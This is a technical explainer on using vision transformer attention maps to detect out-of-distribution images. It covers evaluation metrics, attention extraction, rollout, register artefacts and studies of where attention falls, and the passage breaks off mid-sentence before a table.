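# Detecting out-of-distribution images with the attention maps of vision transformers: methods and limits

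## Out-of-distribution detection and the attention map

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not resemble a model's training data. For an image classifier, these are usually images of objects that belong to none of the training classes. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie, which it should reject rather than label as a dish. Images from the same kind of data and the same classes as the training set are called in-distribution (ID).

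Vision transformers (ViTs) are image models that cut a picture into patches. They compute weights, called attention, that set how much each patch contributes to the model's internal summary of the picture. These weights form an attention map when laid out on the grid of patches. Some researchers use the pattern in this map to detect unfamiliar images.

### Why a classifier needs a detector

An image classifier computes one number, called a logit, for each class in its training set. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The probabilities of the known classes add up to 100%, with no probability assigned to "none of these", so a classifier of cats and dogs must label an airplane as one or the other.

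A classifier may assign an out-of-distribution image to one of its classes with great confidence. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so in a two-class model a lead of 3 gives the winning class a probability of 95%, whatever the image shows. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, pointed out that small additions to a logit can change the probabilities substantially because the exponential function grows so fast. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

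Ordinary training does little to stop a model from confidently mislabeling unfamiliar images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) consider a model trained only to tell cars from trucks. A dog differs from both, but the training doesn't reward the model for learning how. If the dog has a feature that distinguishes trucks from cars, the model may confidently label it a truck.

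Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that, under a mild condition, a ReLU network's confidence tends to 100% as an input is multiplied by ever larger factors. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so a network built from them is linear within each of a finite number of regions of its input space. A large enough factor moves the input into an outermost region, where it stays as the factor grows. There the logits grow at different rates, and the widening gap between the largest and the rest drives the confidence towards 100%. The theorem needs inputs of unlimited size, whereas pixel values lie in a fixed range, so it does not directly apply to images. It also does not cover ViTs, whose units are not piecewise linear. It does show that confidence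 need not fall with distance from the training data. Hein and colleagues also showed that confidence does fall in a network built from bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples, so the problem is not inherent in classification.

An OOD detector adds a score and a threshold to a classifier. The score s(x) is a single number for each image x, and here a higher score means a less familiar image. If s(x) exceeds the threshold τ, the detector flags the image as OOD; otherwise, it keeps the classifier's answer. Many papers use the opposite sign, so familiar images score higher, but the two conventions are equivalent.

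Hendrycks and Gimpel tried about the simplest score available, the highest softmax probability, and treated a low value as a sign that an image was out of distribution. It worked better than the 91% confidence on noise would suggest. In a random pair of one real digit and one noise image, the digit received the higher confidence 90% of the time. The confidence is therefore misleading as an absolute number, but a detector needs only the ranking, which is informative.

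### New classes and changed conditions

A semantic shift from the training data brings in new classes, while a covariate shift keeps the classes but changes their appearance, for example through blur, lighting or a different drawing style. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), which introduced a test set of new classes with as little other change as possible, defines semantic shift as a test set whose labels never occur in training. It defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images, P(X), that leaves the probability of each class given an image, P(Y|X), unchanged. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a bicycle that appears to a system with no category for bicycles, and covariate shift with a system that encounters familiar categories at night.

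Most researchers want a detector to flag only images of new classes. A good classifier should still recognize a blurred cat as a cat, so *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several detectors, counts images with covariate shift as in-distribution. This convention does not suit every use. Yang and colleagues note that in high-risk work such as medical image classification, one may want a very conservative model that makes predictions only for images just like those in its training data.

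Detectors do not separate new classes from covariate shift as cleanly as the definitions suggest. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading methods meant to detect new classes relied heavily on covariate shift. This reliance is hard to notice when the OOD test images also look different overall, but it becomes clear when the test includes altered images of known classes, which the detectors wrongly flag. A simple probabilistic model of low-level image statistics, with no representation of objects, detected covariate shift almost perfectly. A very high detection rate may therefore reflect only differences in texture, colour or sharpness between two datasets.

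How hard the task is depends mostly on how close the OOD images come to the training data. Researchers speak of near-OOD images, which closely resemble it, and far-OOD images, which plainly do not. Three small datasets supply the standard examples:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number of images, of the same size, in 100 classes, including kinds of fish, flowers, fruit, trees, insects and household devices. Both CIFAR sets reserve 10,000 images for testing.
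- SVHN, short for Street View House Numbers, consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers.

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) treat CIFAR-10 as near-OOD and SVHN as far-OOD for a model trained on CIFAR-100. Near-OOD classes can closely resemble the training classes. In *OODformer*, an early study of OOD detection with ViTs, Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2021) observe that CIFAR-10 has a class "truck" and CIFAR-100 has a class "pickup truck", so a pickup counts as OOD for a CIFAR-10 model. The benchmark follows the labels, although one could fairly object that a model which calls a pickup a truck has made no mistake.

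### AUROC, AUPR and FPR95

The most common measure of a detector's performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots, for every threshold, the share of OOD images that the detector flags against the share of ID images that it flags by mistake. The area equals the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher score than a random ID image, so a detector that guesses at random gets 50% and one that separates the two groups perfectly gets 100%.

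Suppose, for example, that three ID images score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and three OOD images score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The OOD image at 0.2 scores higher than only one ID image, while those at 0.6 and 0.9 each score higher than all three. The OOD image therefore has the higher score in seven of the nine ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 78%.

Unlike the AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on how rare OOD images are. Precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the detector flags. One standard way to estimate the AUPR is to rank the images from highest to lowest score and average the precision at each OOD image. In the example, the precision is 100% at the first two OOD images and 3/5 at the last, for an average of 87%. If there were ten times as many ID images, ten at each of the same three scores, the AUROC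 would stay at 78%, but twenty ID images would rank above the last OOD image. The precision there would fall to 3/23, and the average would fall to 71%.

An AUPR is hard to interpret without knowing the proportions of ID and OOD images in the test and which group counts as the target. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their digit classifier against all their OOD sets together, the AUPR was 98% with OOD images as the target and 76% with ID images as the target. The 98% is less impressive than it looks, because OOD images made up about four fifths of the test and random scores would have reached 80%.

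FPR95 is the share of OOD images that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images; lower is better. In the toy example, the detector can reach 95% only by accepting all three ID images, and it then also accepts the OOD image at 0.2, so the FPR95 is 33%. FPR95 can be poor even when the AUROC is good. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested a refined softmax score on a CIFAR-100 classifier, using shrunken pictures from another photo collection as the OOD set. The AUROC was 90.7%, but the FPR95 was 44.3%.

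Fort and colleagues took a ViT that others had pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs, and trained it further on CIFAR-100. Against CIFAR-10, a near dataset, the highest softmax probability reached an AUROC of 91.9%, and a score based on the distance between the image's internal vector and those of the training classes reached 95.5%. The best earlier result was about 85%. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution set, the same scores reached 97.7% and 98.4%, so performance depends on which of the two the model is trained on. Against SVHN, a far dataset, the AUROC was around 98% or higher. The three researchers also tried the CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 task themselves, in a version made easier for people, and estimated human performance at 96%.

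### From patches to attention weights

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translating text. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with few changes, producing the standard ViT design. The figures below are for the ViT-Base model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

The model cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 768 numbers, called a token. (The two figures are equal by coincidence; larger models use longer vectors.) The model then puts one extra learned vector in front, the class token, often written [CLS], which brings the total to 197 tokens. The class token corresponds to no part of the image and gathers information from the patches.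 The model also adds a learned position vector to each token, because otherwise it would have no information about the order of the patches.

The tokens now pass through 12 layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a small network then processes every token separately. Attention works with three vectors per token, which the model obtains by multiplying the token by three learned matrices:

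- the query, which stands for what the token is looking for;
- the key, against which other tokens' queries are matched;
- the value, which is the content the token passes on.

To update a token, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token, itself included. It divides the results by √d, where d is the length of the query, and applies softmax. The outcome is a set of 197 positive weights that add up to 1. The token then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole step is

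softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V,

where softmax acts on each row separately. The division is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the components are independent with variance 1, the dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large values push softmax into a range where it hardly responds to training.

If the class token's query has scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three patches, and we ignore the other tokens, the attention weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The same property at the output makes a classifier give an answer even for an out-of-distribution image, such as an airplane. Within the network, a row of attention weights adds up to 1 whether some patch matches the query well or all of them match it badly.

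Each layer performs this computation in 12 parallel attention heads. Each head has its own learned matrices and uses queries, keys and values of 64 numbers, so √d is 8. The model joins the 12 outputs end to end, which restores the length of 768, and mixes them with another linear map. It then adds the result to the token's vector from before the attention step. The small network that follows also adds its output to its input. These additions, called residual connections, preserve much of the information already in a token, including what the current layer's attention weights leave out. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the class token's vector.

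### The row that becomes a map

The matrix A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) has 197 rows and 197 columns. The entry in row i and column j is the weight of token j's value in the output for token i. The usual attention map comes from the class token's row. The code by Gosthipaty and Paul (2022) in *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* takes the first row of each head's matrix in the last layer and drops the first entry, which is the class token's weight on itself. It puts the other 196 weights back onto the 14 by 14 grid and enlarges the grid to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives a heatmap to lay over the picture. With 12 heads, there are 12 maps.

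Using the class token's row makes sense for a classifier because it is the only row in the last layer that affects the answer. No later step uses the patch tokens. The first column would show how much each patch takes from the class token, and the other rows show exchanges between patches.

The map also shows only a small part of what the model computes. With 12 layers of 12 heads, the model produces 144 attention matrices for a single image. These contain about 5.6 million attention weights, and one map includes 196 of them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used attention rollout to draw on all the layers. This method averages the heads' matrices within each layer and multiplies the results across successive layers.

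### What the weights could add

There is some reason to expect attention maps to help detect out-of-distribution images. Koner and colleagues trained a ViT on CIFAR-10 and compared its last-layer attention for two pictures. For a truck, the class token's attention weights fell mostly on the truck. For a mountain, which belongs to no CIFAR-10 class, they fell mostly on the sky and the water. These two pictures illustrate a difference but don't measure how reliable it is. The paper's detector computes its scores from the class token's final vector and the softmax output, not from the attention map. Other researchers score the maps directly, for instance by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, on the heatmaps of familiar images.

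Can the pattern of attention weights be used to detect out-of-distribution images? If so, does it provide any information beyond the vectors the network already computes?

The argument against using attention weights is that they record only where the class token took its information from, while the values carry the information itself. A truck and a pickup in the same spot could produce nearly the same map but different class token vectors. The argument for using the weights is that the vector is a sum, so quite different attention patterns can produce similar vectors, and the map might preserve a difference that the vector has lost. Which of these matters more is an empirical question.

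Li and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, then tested it on dogs. A distance-based score on the network's internal vectors reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance, because the training had not required the network to learn what separates a dog from a cat. A ViT's attention weights are learned through the same kind of training, so they seem likely to have the same weakness, though large-scale pre-training on many more classes may reduce it.

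The bar for the second question is also high. An attention-based detector with an AUROC of 95% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 would show that the attention weights help distinguish the two datasets, but Fort and colleagues had already reached that AUROC with the vectors alone.

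## Extracting an attention map from a vision transformer

The usual attention map is the class token's row in the last layer, but a detector can use any layer, head or token, or combine several. An OOD score can only reflect differences between images that the extracted map retains. For example, averaging over heads can give the same map for two images even when the maps from their individual heads are quite different.

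### The layer and the query token

Deeper layers tend to gather information from farther away. Gosthipaty and Paul measured this by adding up each patch's distances to the other patches, weighted by attention. Some heads drew mostly on neighbouring patches and others on the whole image. Heads also reached farther in a model pre-trained on ImageNet-21k than in one trained only on ImageNet-1k, a smaller set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Two models with the same design can therefore give different kinds of map at the same layer.

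The last layer's attention map is closest to the classifier's answer, but by then each patch token also contains information from other patches, mixed in over eleven earlier layers. A large weight on the top-left token therefore doesn't mean that the model used the top-left corner of the image. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) found a related problem in a six-layer language model, whose attention weights had clear patterns only in the first few layers and were almost uniform above the third. They suggest that the deeper tokens may all carry similar information, in which case it matters little which one receives the weight.

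The class token's row suits a model that classifies from the class token, but Swin and the Pyramid Vision Transformer have no class token and classify from the average of their final patch tokens. For these models, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, averaged the attention weights over all query tokens and heads, so the map shows how much attention each patch receives from the others. This average suits models in which every final token affects the classification. In the last layer of a standard ViT, it would consist almost entirely of the 196 patch rows, which have no effect on the classification.

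Rescaling the map can remove information too. Once the code drops the class token's weight on itself, the patch weights no longer add up to 1. If that dropped weight is 0.2 for one image and 0.6 for another, the patch weights add up to 0.8 and 0.4. Rescaling both maps to a total of 1 makes their patterns easier to compare but removes that difference. Dividing each map by its largest weight, as Gosthipaty and Paul's code does before it displays a rollout map, also hides the difference.

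Enlarging the grid to a heatmap adds no information, since all 50,176 pixels are computed from the same 196 numbers. Published heatmaps often look finer because researchers gave the model a larger image. Baxevanakis and colleagues used images of 800 by 800 pixels for some of their heatmaps, which would give 2,500 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

### Before or after the softmax

The model multiplies the values by the weights that the softmax outputs, so these weights are the natural choice for describing what the layer did. As the earlier example showed, they do not measure how well the patches match the query overall. The softmax removes only this overall level, because the logarithm of each weight equals its score minus a constant shared by the whole row.

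The overall level of the scores in a row might help a detector, because an unfamiliar image could match the query poorly everywhere, but training does not fix this level. Adding the same vector to every key shifts all the scores in a row equally and leaves the attention weights unchanged, so two networks with identical outputs can have very different levels. The level may still differ between familiar and unfamiliar images within a particular network, but this has to be tested.

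The term "attention scores" is ambiguous, so comparing implementations requires checking which quantity each one uses. Gosthipaty and Paul use the term for the weights after the softmax. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, at one point use it for the dot products of queries and keys.

### Separate heads or an average

Averaging the heads reduces 12 maps to one and can hide the differences between them. Suppose an image has four patches and the model has two heads. One head splits its weight equally between patches 1 and 2, and the other between patches 3 and 4. Their average puts 25% on every patch, as it would if both heads spread their weight evenly over all four.

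Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weight. For weights p₁ to pₙ, it is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Dividing by log n gives a value from 0, when all the weight is on one patch, to 1, when the weight is spread evenly. Some detectors use entropy as an OOD score. In the example, the two specialised heads each have an entropy of 0.5, but their average has an entropy of 1. The entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies, and the gap grows as the heads' weights differ more.

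Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, measured both quantities in two ViTs with 16 heads. They trained the first with DINOv2, a label-free method that trains a network to produce matching outputs for different crops of a picture. For the second, they added two training objectives. In one, they chose a random box in the picture, switched off all but the five heads with the most attention inside it, and trained the network's output to match its output for the box alone. In the other, they did the same for the area outside the box.

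| Training | Average entropy of single heads | Entropy of the averaged map |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.884 | 0.927 |
| DINOv2 with the added objectives | 0.749 | 0.917 |

The heads of the second model are clearly more focused, and they focus on different parts of the picture. Averaging the maps shrinks the difference between the models from 0.135 to 0.010. The study did not address whether averaging hides as much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. Averaging probably hides less in models whose heads all do much the same thing.

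Keeping the heads separate gives a detector 2,352 numbers per image from a ViT-Base instead of 196, so it needs more familiar images to learn each number's normal range. The heads' numbering is also arbitrary, so a detector built on "head 7" of one model will not transfer to another.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema designed attention rollout to trace the information in a deep token back through all the layers to the input. They first average the heads in each layer, which gives one matrix A per layer. To account for the residual connection, they treat the new token as half old vector and half attention output:

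Â = ½A + ½I,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They then multiply the matrices, from the last layer L down to the first:

R = Â_L · … · Â₂ · Â₁.

The multiplication adds up all the paths by which information can travel, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes out this sum for three tokens and two layers, an example small enough to follow easily with numbers.

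Take a class token and two patches. In layer 1, the attention rows are [0.2, 0.6, 0.2] for the class token, [0.1, 0.8, 0.1] for patch 1 and [0.1, 0.1, 0.8] for patch 2. Averaging with the identity gives:

- class token: [0.6, 0.3, 0.1]
- patch 1: [0.05, 0.9, 0.05]
- patch 2: [0.05, 0.05, 0.9]

In layer 2, only the class token's row matters. It is [0.2, 0.2, 0.6], which becomes [0.6, 0.1, 0.3]. Rollout uses these three numbers to weight the three rows from layer 1:

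0.6 × [0.6, 0.3, 0.1] + 0.1 × [0.05, 0.9, 0.05] + 0.3 × [0.05, 0.05, 0.9] = [0.38, 0.285, 0.335].

In the last layer, the class token gives patch 2 three times as much attention as patch 1. In the rollout, the ratio is only 1.2 to 1, because the class token's attention in layer 1 was 3 to 1 the other way, and it carried much of what it gathered there into layer 2. The remaining 0.38 of the rollout weight belongs to the class token's starting vector, which is the same for every image. A last-layer map leaves out the layer 1 step, while rollout includes it but nearly evens out the last layer's difference between the patches. The better map for detection depends on where in the network unfamiliar images cause a difference.

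Rollout makes strong simplifications. It assumes that a token's old vector and the attention output contribute equally, but if the attention output is short compared with the old vector, it changes the token very little, whatever the weights. Rollout also leaves out the values and the small network in each layer. According to Chefer and colleagues, it does not distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, so contributions that should cancel out add up instead, and it often highlights irrelevant tokens.

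Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on two models that process text, not images. The first predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. On 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation between these changes and the class token's attention weights was 0.29 for the last layer alone and 0.71 for rollout. The improvement was smaller for the second model, which judges the sentiment of film reviews. For that model, they used gradients to measure each word's importance, and the correlation was 0.09 for the last layer and 0.13 for rollout.

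### Gradient-weighted maps

Rollout gives one map per image, whatever class one asks about. Chefer and colleagues wanted a map for a chosen class, so that a picture of a cat and a dog would have one map for "cat" and another for "dog". Their method works backwards from the logit of that class:

1. It computes the gradient of the logit with respect to every attention weight, meaning how much the logit would change if the weight changed slightly.
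2. It divides responsibility for the logit among the units of each layer in turn, which gives every attention weight a relevance.
3. It multiplies gradient by relevance, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads.
4. It adds the identity matrix and multiplies the layers together, as in rollout.

The gradients let the map include the effects of the values and of all later layers, which raw attention leaves out. They also make the map depend on which class is chosen. This is a problem for out-of-distribution images because the obvious choice is the predicted class, which is always wrong when the image belongs to a new class. If a classifier of cats and dogs is given an image of an airplane, the map marks the evidence for "cat" or for "dog", and a small change to the image that flips the prediction can replace one map with the other.

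Such a map may still help a detector, since evidence for a wrong label could look unusual. But the map also contains information from the classifier's output. If it detects unfamiliar images well, one cannot attribute that to the attention weights alone without also testing the output by itself.

### Artefact tokens and registers

In many ViTs, a few background patches receive very large attention weights. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2023) found these artefacts in models trained with labels, with captions and without annotation. In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2% of the tokens had output vectors with norms roughly ten times those of the rest. These tokens mostly came from patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

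These tokens hold little information about their own patch. Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on single tokens and could recover a token's position 42% of the time from ordinary tokens but only 23% from long ones. The long tokens were far better for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier was right 17% of the time with one ordinary token, 79% with one long token and 87% with the class token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image.

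A bright spot on an empty patch of sky may therefore carry no information about the sky. It also darkens the rest of a heatmap that is scaled to its maximum. If one token takes 40% of the weight and 195 others share the remaining 60% equally, each of the others is less than 1% as bright as the first. A detector could also learn to separate two datasets by how much plain background they contain, because that affects where artefacts can form.

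Darcet and colleagues proposed adding a few extra learned tokens, called registers, to the input. The model can store global information in them and discards them at the end. A single register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, though they used four in most experiments. Adding registers to DINOv2 raised the success rate of LOST, an algorithm that finds objects from the network's internal vectors, from 35% to 55% on one photo collection. With OpenCLIP, a model trained on captions, the rate fell slightly, from 39% to 37%. Code that extracts a map from a model with registers must also leave out the weights on the registers, or those weights will end up on the patch grid.

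Vector length is an unreliable way to find the artefacts. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that a token in the second-largest DINOv2 model can dominate the attention map without having an unusually long vector. They also found long vectors in some small models, whereas Darcet and colleagues had seen them only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes. Anyone building a detector should therefore inspect the attention weights directly, even in a small model.

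Retraining a model with registers takes a lot of compute. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids this by tracing the long vectors to a small number of neurons. Editing the activity of these neurons while the model runs gives an existing network the effect of registers and cleans up its attention maps. New models can include registers from the start. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated ViT design, has four by default and reports fewer background artefacts.

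Removing artefacts changes the map but may improve it only modestly. Nozawa and colleagues outlined objects by averaging the last-layer maps of public models and keeping every patch above the mean weight. On ImageNet pictures with hand-drawn outlines, the overlap with the true object was 52.4% for DINOv2 and 53.7% for the version with registers, but the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 76.1% to 74.0%. DeiT III, a model trained with labels, had an overlap of only 38.2%, and its maps had much more severe artefacts.

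### Does the map show what the model used?

A large attention weight does not guarantee a large influence. Suppose the class token gives one patch a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1, and their value vectors have components of 0.1 and 5 in the direction that matters for the answer. The first patch then contributes 0.09 and the second 0.5. Chefer and colleagues call it "myopic" to treat attention as only the match between queries and keys, because this leaves out the values and the other layers. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) warn more broadly that explanations made after training are separate from the prediction process and may not reflect the model's real reasoning.

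One can test a map by removing the regions it highlights and checking whether the output changes. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (July 2026) did this in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* for a system that recognises AI-generated product photos. They froze the system's main component, a large ViT, and trained a small classification head on its output. They compared 17 kinds of map with a map of random noise. Two of the 17 were also controls, made without using the model: a blob in the centre of the picture and a map of the picture's edges.

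For each map, they blurred the highlighted regions in order of importance and measured the average drop in the system's output. They used 200 real photos with an AI-edited region and 60 fully generated images. On the edited photos, they also used average precision to measure how well the map picked out the pixels inside the edited region. Average precision is higher when those pixels rank near the top.

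| Map | Drop beyond random map, edited photos | Drop beyond random map, generated photos | Average precision for edited region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring one patch at a time | 0.176 | 0.113 | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.078 | 0.360 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.065 | −0.032 | 0.387 |
| Centre blob | 0.037 | −0.058 | 0.462 |
| Edges | 0.015 | −0.037 | 0.380 |
| Random noise | 0 | 0 | 0.170 |

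Rollout beat the random map on both the edited and the generated photos by more than chance would explain. Last-layer attention did so only on the edited photos. This may be partly because the system's classification head receives a weighted sum of all the final tokens, so information can reach the prediction without passing through the class token's attention row, unlike in a standard ViT.

The last column shows that judging maps by eye can be misleading. The centre blob located the edited regions better than either attention map because edits in this dataset tend to lie near the centre. Nozawa and colleagues found that DINOv2's heads also concentrate around the middle of the picture when averaged over ImageNet. A map may therefore cover the main object because photographers tend to centre it. Last-layer attention had higher precision than rollout but a smaller effect, so greater overlap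 did not mean greater influence.

These rankings depend on the test. Kuturin and colleagues first ran the test on an earlier version of their system, which called 96 of 100 edited photos real. No map beat the random one on those photos, apparently because the system's output hardly varied. When they replaced regions of the photos with their average colour instead of blurring them, still on the earlier version, their own region-based maps went from worse than random to better than random, though the uncertainty was large in both cases. They did not repeat this check on the final system, so rollout's good result has been shown only for blurring.

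Gradient weighting produced a blank attention map for every photo. The software computed the reported attention weights separately from the ones it used to produce the output, so the output had no gradient with respect to the reported weights. Checking for blank maps before computing a score would catch this failure.

Another common check replaces part of the trained model with a random or deliberately mistrained version. If a map stays the same, it cannot explain what that part learned. Kuturin and colleagues retrained the classification head on shuffled labels, but this cannot change rollout or last-layer attention. Both maps depend only on attention weights, which the model computes in the encoder, before the head. Randomizing the encoder's layers would be an informative test of these maps, but they did not do this.

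For the same reason, an attention map can reflect which classes the head has learned only if training also changed the encoder. The earlier and final versions of the photo system shared an encoder, so a photo has the same rollout map in both, even when one classifies it as real and the other as generated. Likewise, if someone trains only a new head on a frozen ViT, the map for a pickup truck is the same whether or not "pickup truck" is among the classes. A detector can still compare that map with the maps of the training images.

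## What vision transformers attend to in unfamiliar images

A detector that compares attention maps can work only if unfamiliar images produce unusual maps. There are good reasons both to expect this and to doubt it, and few researchers have measured it directly.

### Why the map might change

Training with class labels adjusts the query and key matrices to reduce errors on the known classes. If wheels help the network recognise trucks, training tends to improve the match between the class token's query and the keys of wheel patches. Training doesn't do this for parts that never occur in the training images, so the keys of an unfamiliar object's patches may match the query poorly.

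The effect of a poor match depends on the rest of the picture. Suppose a picture has 196 patches, and the class token's weight on itself is ignored. If a truck covers 40 patches that score 3 each and all the other patches score 0, the truck receives 84% of the weight. If an unfamiliar object covers the same 40 patches but also scores 0, the attention is scattered equally over all the patches and the object receives only 20%.

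Now suppose that 80 patches of sky score 2, because sky helps the network recognise airplanes. The sky receives 84% of the weight and the unfamiliar object only 6%. This attention is misplaced rather than scattered, and would be harder to detect from the spread of the weights alone. On the earlier scale from 0 to 1, the entropy is 0.82 for the truck, 1 for the scattered map and 0.93 for the misplaced one.

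The patches may also receive less weight overall. The class token's attention weights must add up to 1, but they include its weight on itself, which can grow when no patch matches well.

### Why the map might stay the same

Training on known classes does not lower the attention scores of unseen objects. A network that has learned to match the eyes, legs and fur of cats and horses will find all three on most unfamiliar mammals. The more an OOD image resembles the training data, the more of these parts it shares with the known classes, and the less the attention map should change. The map should therefore help least with near-OOD images, which are the hardest to detect, since the largest changes should occur for far-OOD images, such as house numbers, that other scores already detect well.

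Attention may also go to any object that stands out from its surroundings, whether or not its class was in the training data. An animal of an unfamiliar class in the middle of the frame would then produce an ordinary attention map.

*A^2* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) measured how often attention falls on the main object. It averaged the attention heads of the last layer and compared the resulting map with annotated boxes around the objects. The test used 50,000 validation images from ImageNet and 5,794 images from Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto scenes of land or water. The table gives the average share of the patch weight inside the boxes and the share of images in which the highest-weighted patch was inside a box.

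| Model | Training | Weight in box, ImageNet | Top patch in box, ImageNet | Weight in box, Waterbirds | Top patch in box, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, small | Class labels | 44.2% | 30.1% | 39.4% | 15.7% |
| DINO, small | No labels | 68.1% | 84.9% | 68.9% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2, small | No labels | 74.5% | 83.4% | 82.0% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2, giant | No labels | 67.6% | 76.5% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

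The small DeiT and DINO models have the same design and learned from the same ImageNet photographs, but only DeiT used the labels. DINO's attention still usually peaked on the object, so a network can learn to locate objects without being taught their classes. This supports the idea that attention goes to any salient object, but does not prove it for unknown classes, because DINO's training photographs included many of the same kinds of object.

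The DeiT result weakens the case for using attention on the background as a warning sign. DeiT had learned all the ImageNet classes, yet its highest attention weight fell outside the box in 70% of the pictures, so attention on the background is normal for such a model.

Photographs tend to centre their subjects, which could make attention look better at finding objects than it is. Rammohan and colleagues checked this indirectly by classifying Waterbirds images from a small crop. For the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background, they reported accuracy of 86.3% with a crop from the centre, 94.4% with a crop around the attention peak of the small DINOv2 model, and 93.8% with a crop around the annotated box. The attention therefore located many birds that a central crop would have missed.

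### The truck and the mountain

The truck and mountain figure in Koner and colleagues' paper shows an example of misplaced attention. The class token attends mostly to the truck in the ID picture, but to the sky and water in the OOD picture. Koner and colleagues suggest that the network then predicts a wrong class because the background looks familiar, which is plausible because CIFAR-10 includes airplanes and ships, which often appear against sky or water.

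The figure also shows last-layer maps for three selected patches in each picture. In both the truck and the mountain picture, these patches attend to others of similar colour or texture. If this is typical, the useful change occurs only in the class token's row, and averaging the attention over all query tokens would mostly hide it.

The figure is a selected illustration and doesn't measure how often this pattern occurs. Two other explanations are also possible. A mountain landscape has no compact object like a truck, so the weight might spread to the sky and water even if the network had been trained on that class. The network was also trained on ImageNet before CIFAR-10, and ImageNet has classes such as "alp" and "volcano", so the network had probably seen mountains before, even though they were new to the classifier.

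### Distracted attention in new classes

In *A Hidden Stumbling Block in Generalized Category Discovery*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a similar pattern in photographs of birds, cars and aircraft. They study how to sort unlabelled images into known and new classes. Their training set includes unlabelled images of the new classes, so images of these classes are less unfamiliar to the model than true OOD images.

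One study started from a ViT-Base trained with DINO and fine-tuned only its last layer. In example images, it marked the patches that together held 70% of the class token's attention in that layer. These patches stayed on the object in labelled images but spread into the background in unlabelled ones, especially those of new classes.

Xu and colleagues suspect that the missing labels are part of the cause of this distraction. Labelled pictures of one class have different backgrounds, so the network learns to rely on the object they share. For an unlabelled picture, the network learns to match two altered versions of the same photograph, which have nearly the same background, so it can use the background to match them. This explanation depends on whether the pictures were labelled, not on whether their class is new to the network. It is incomplete, because their figure shows similar distraction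 in the original DINO model, which was trained without labels.

The 70% masks may exaggerate the distraction. Rammohan and colleagues found that the DINO ViT-Base puts 65% of its attention inside the boxes on Waterbirds images, which use birds from the same collection that Xu and colleagues used. A mask that must hold 70% of the attention will therefore often include some background, even though the highest weight is on the bird in 93% of the images.

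Xu and colleagues also trained a module to remove unimportant patches, which gives an indirect test. If distraction mainly affected new classes, removing the background should help those classes most. The gains in accuracy on unlabelled images vary too much to support this:

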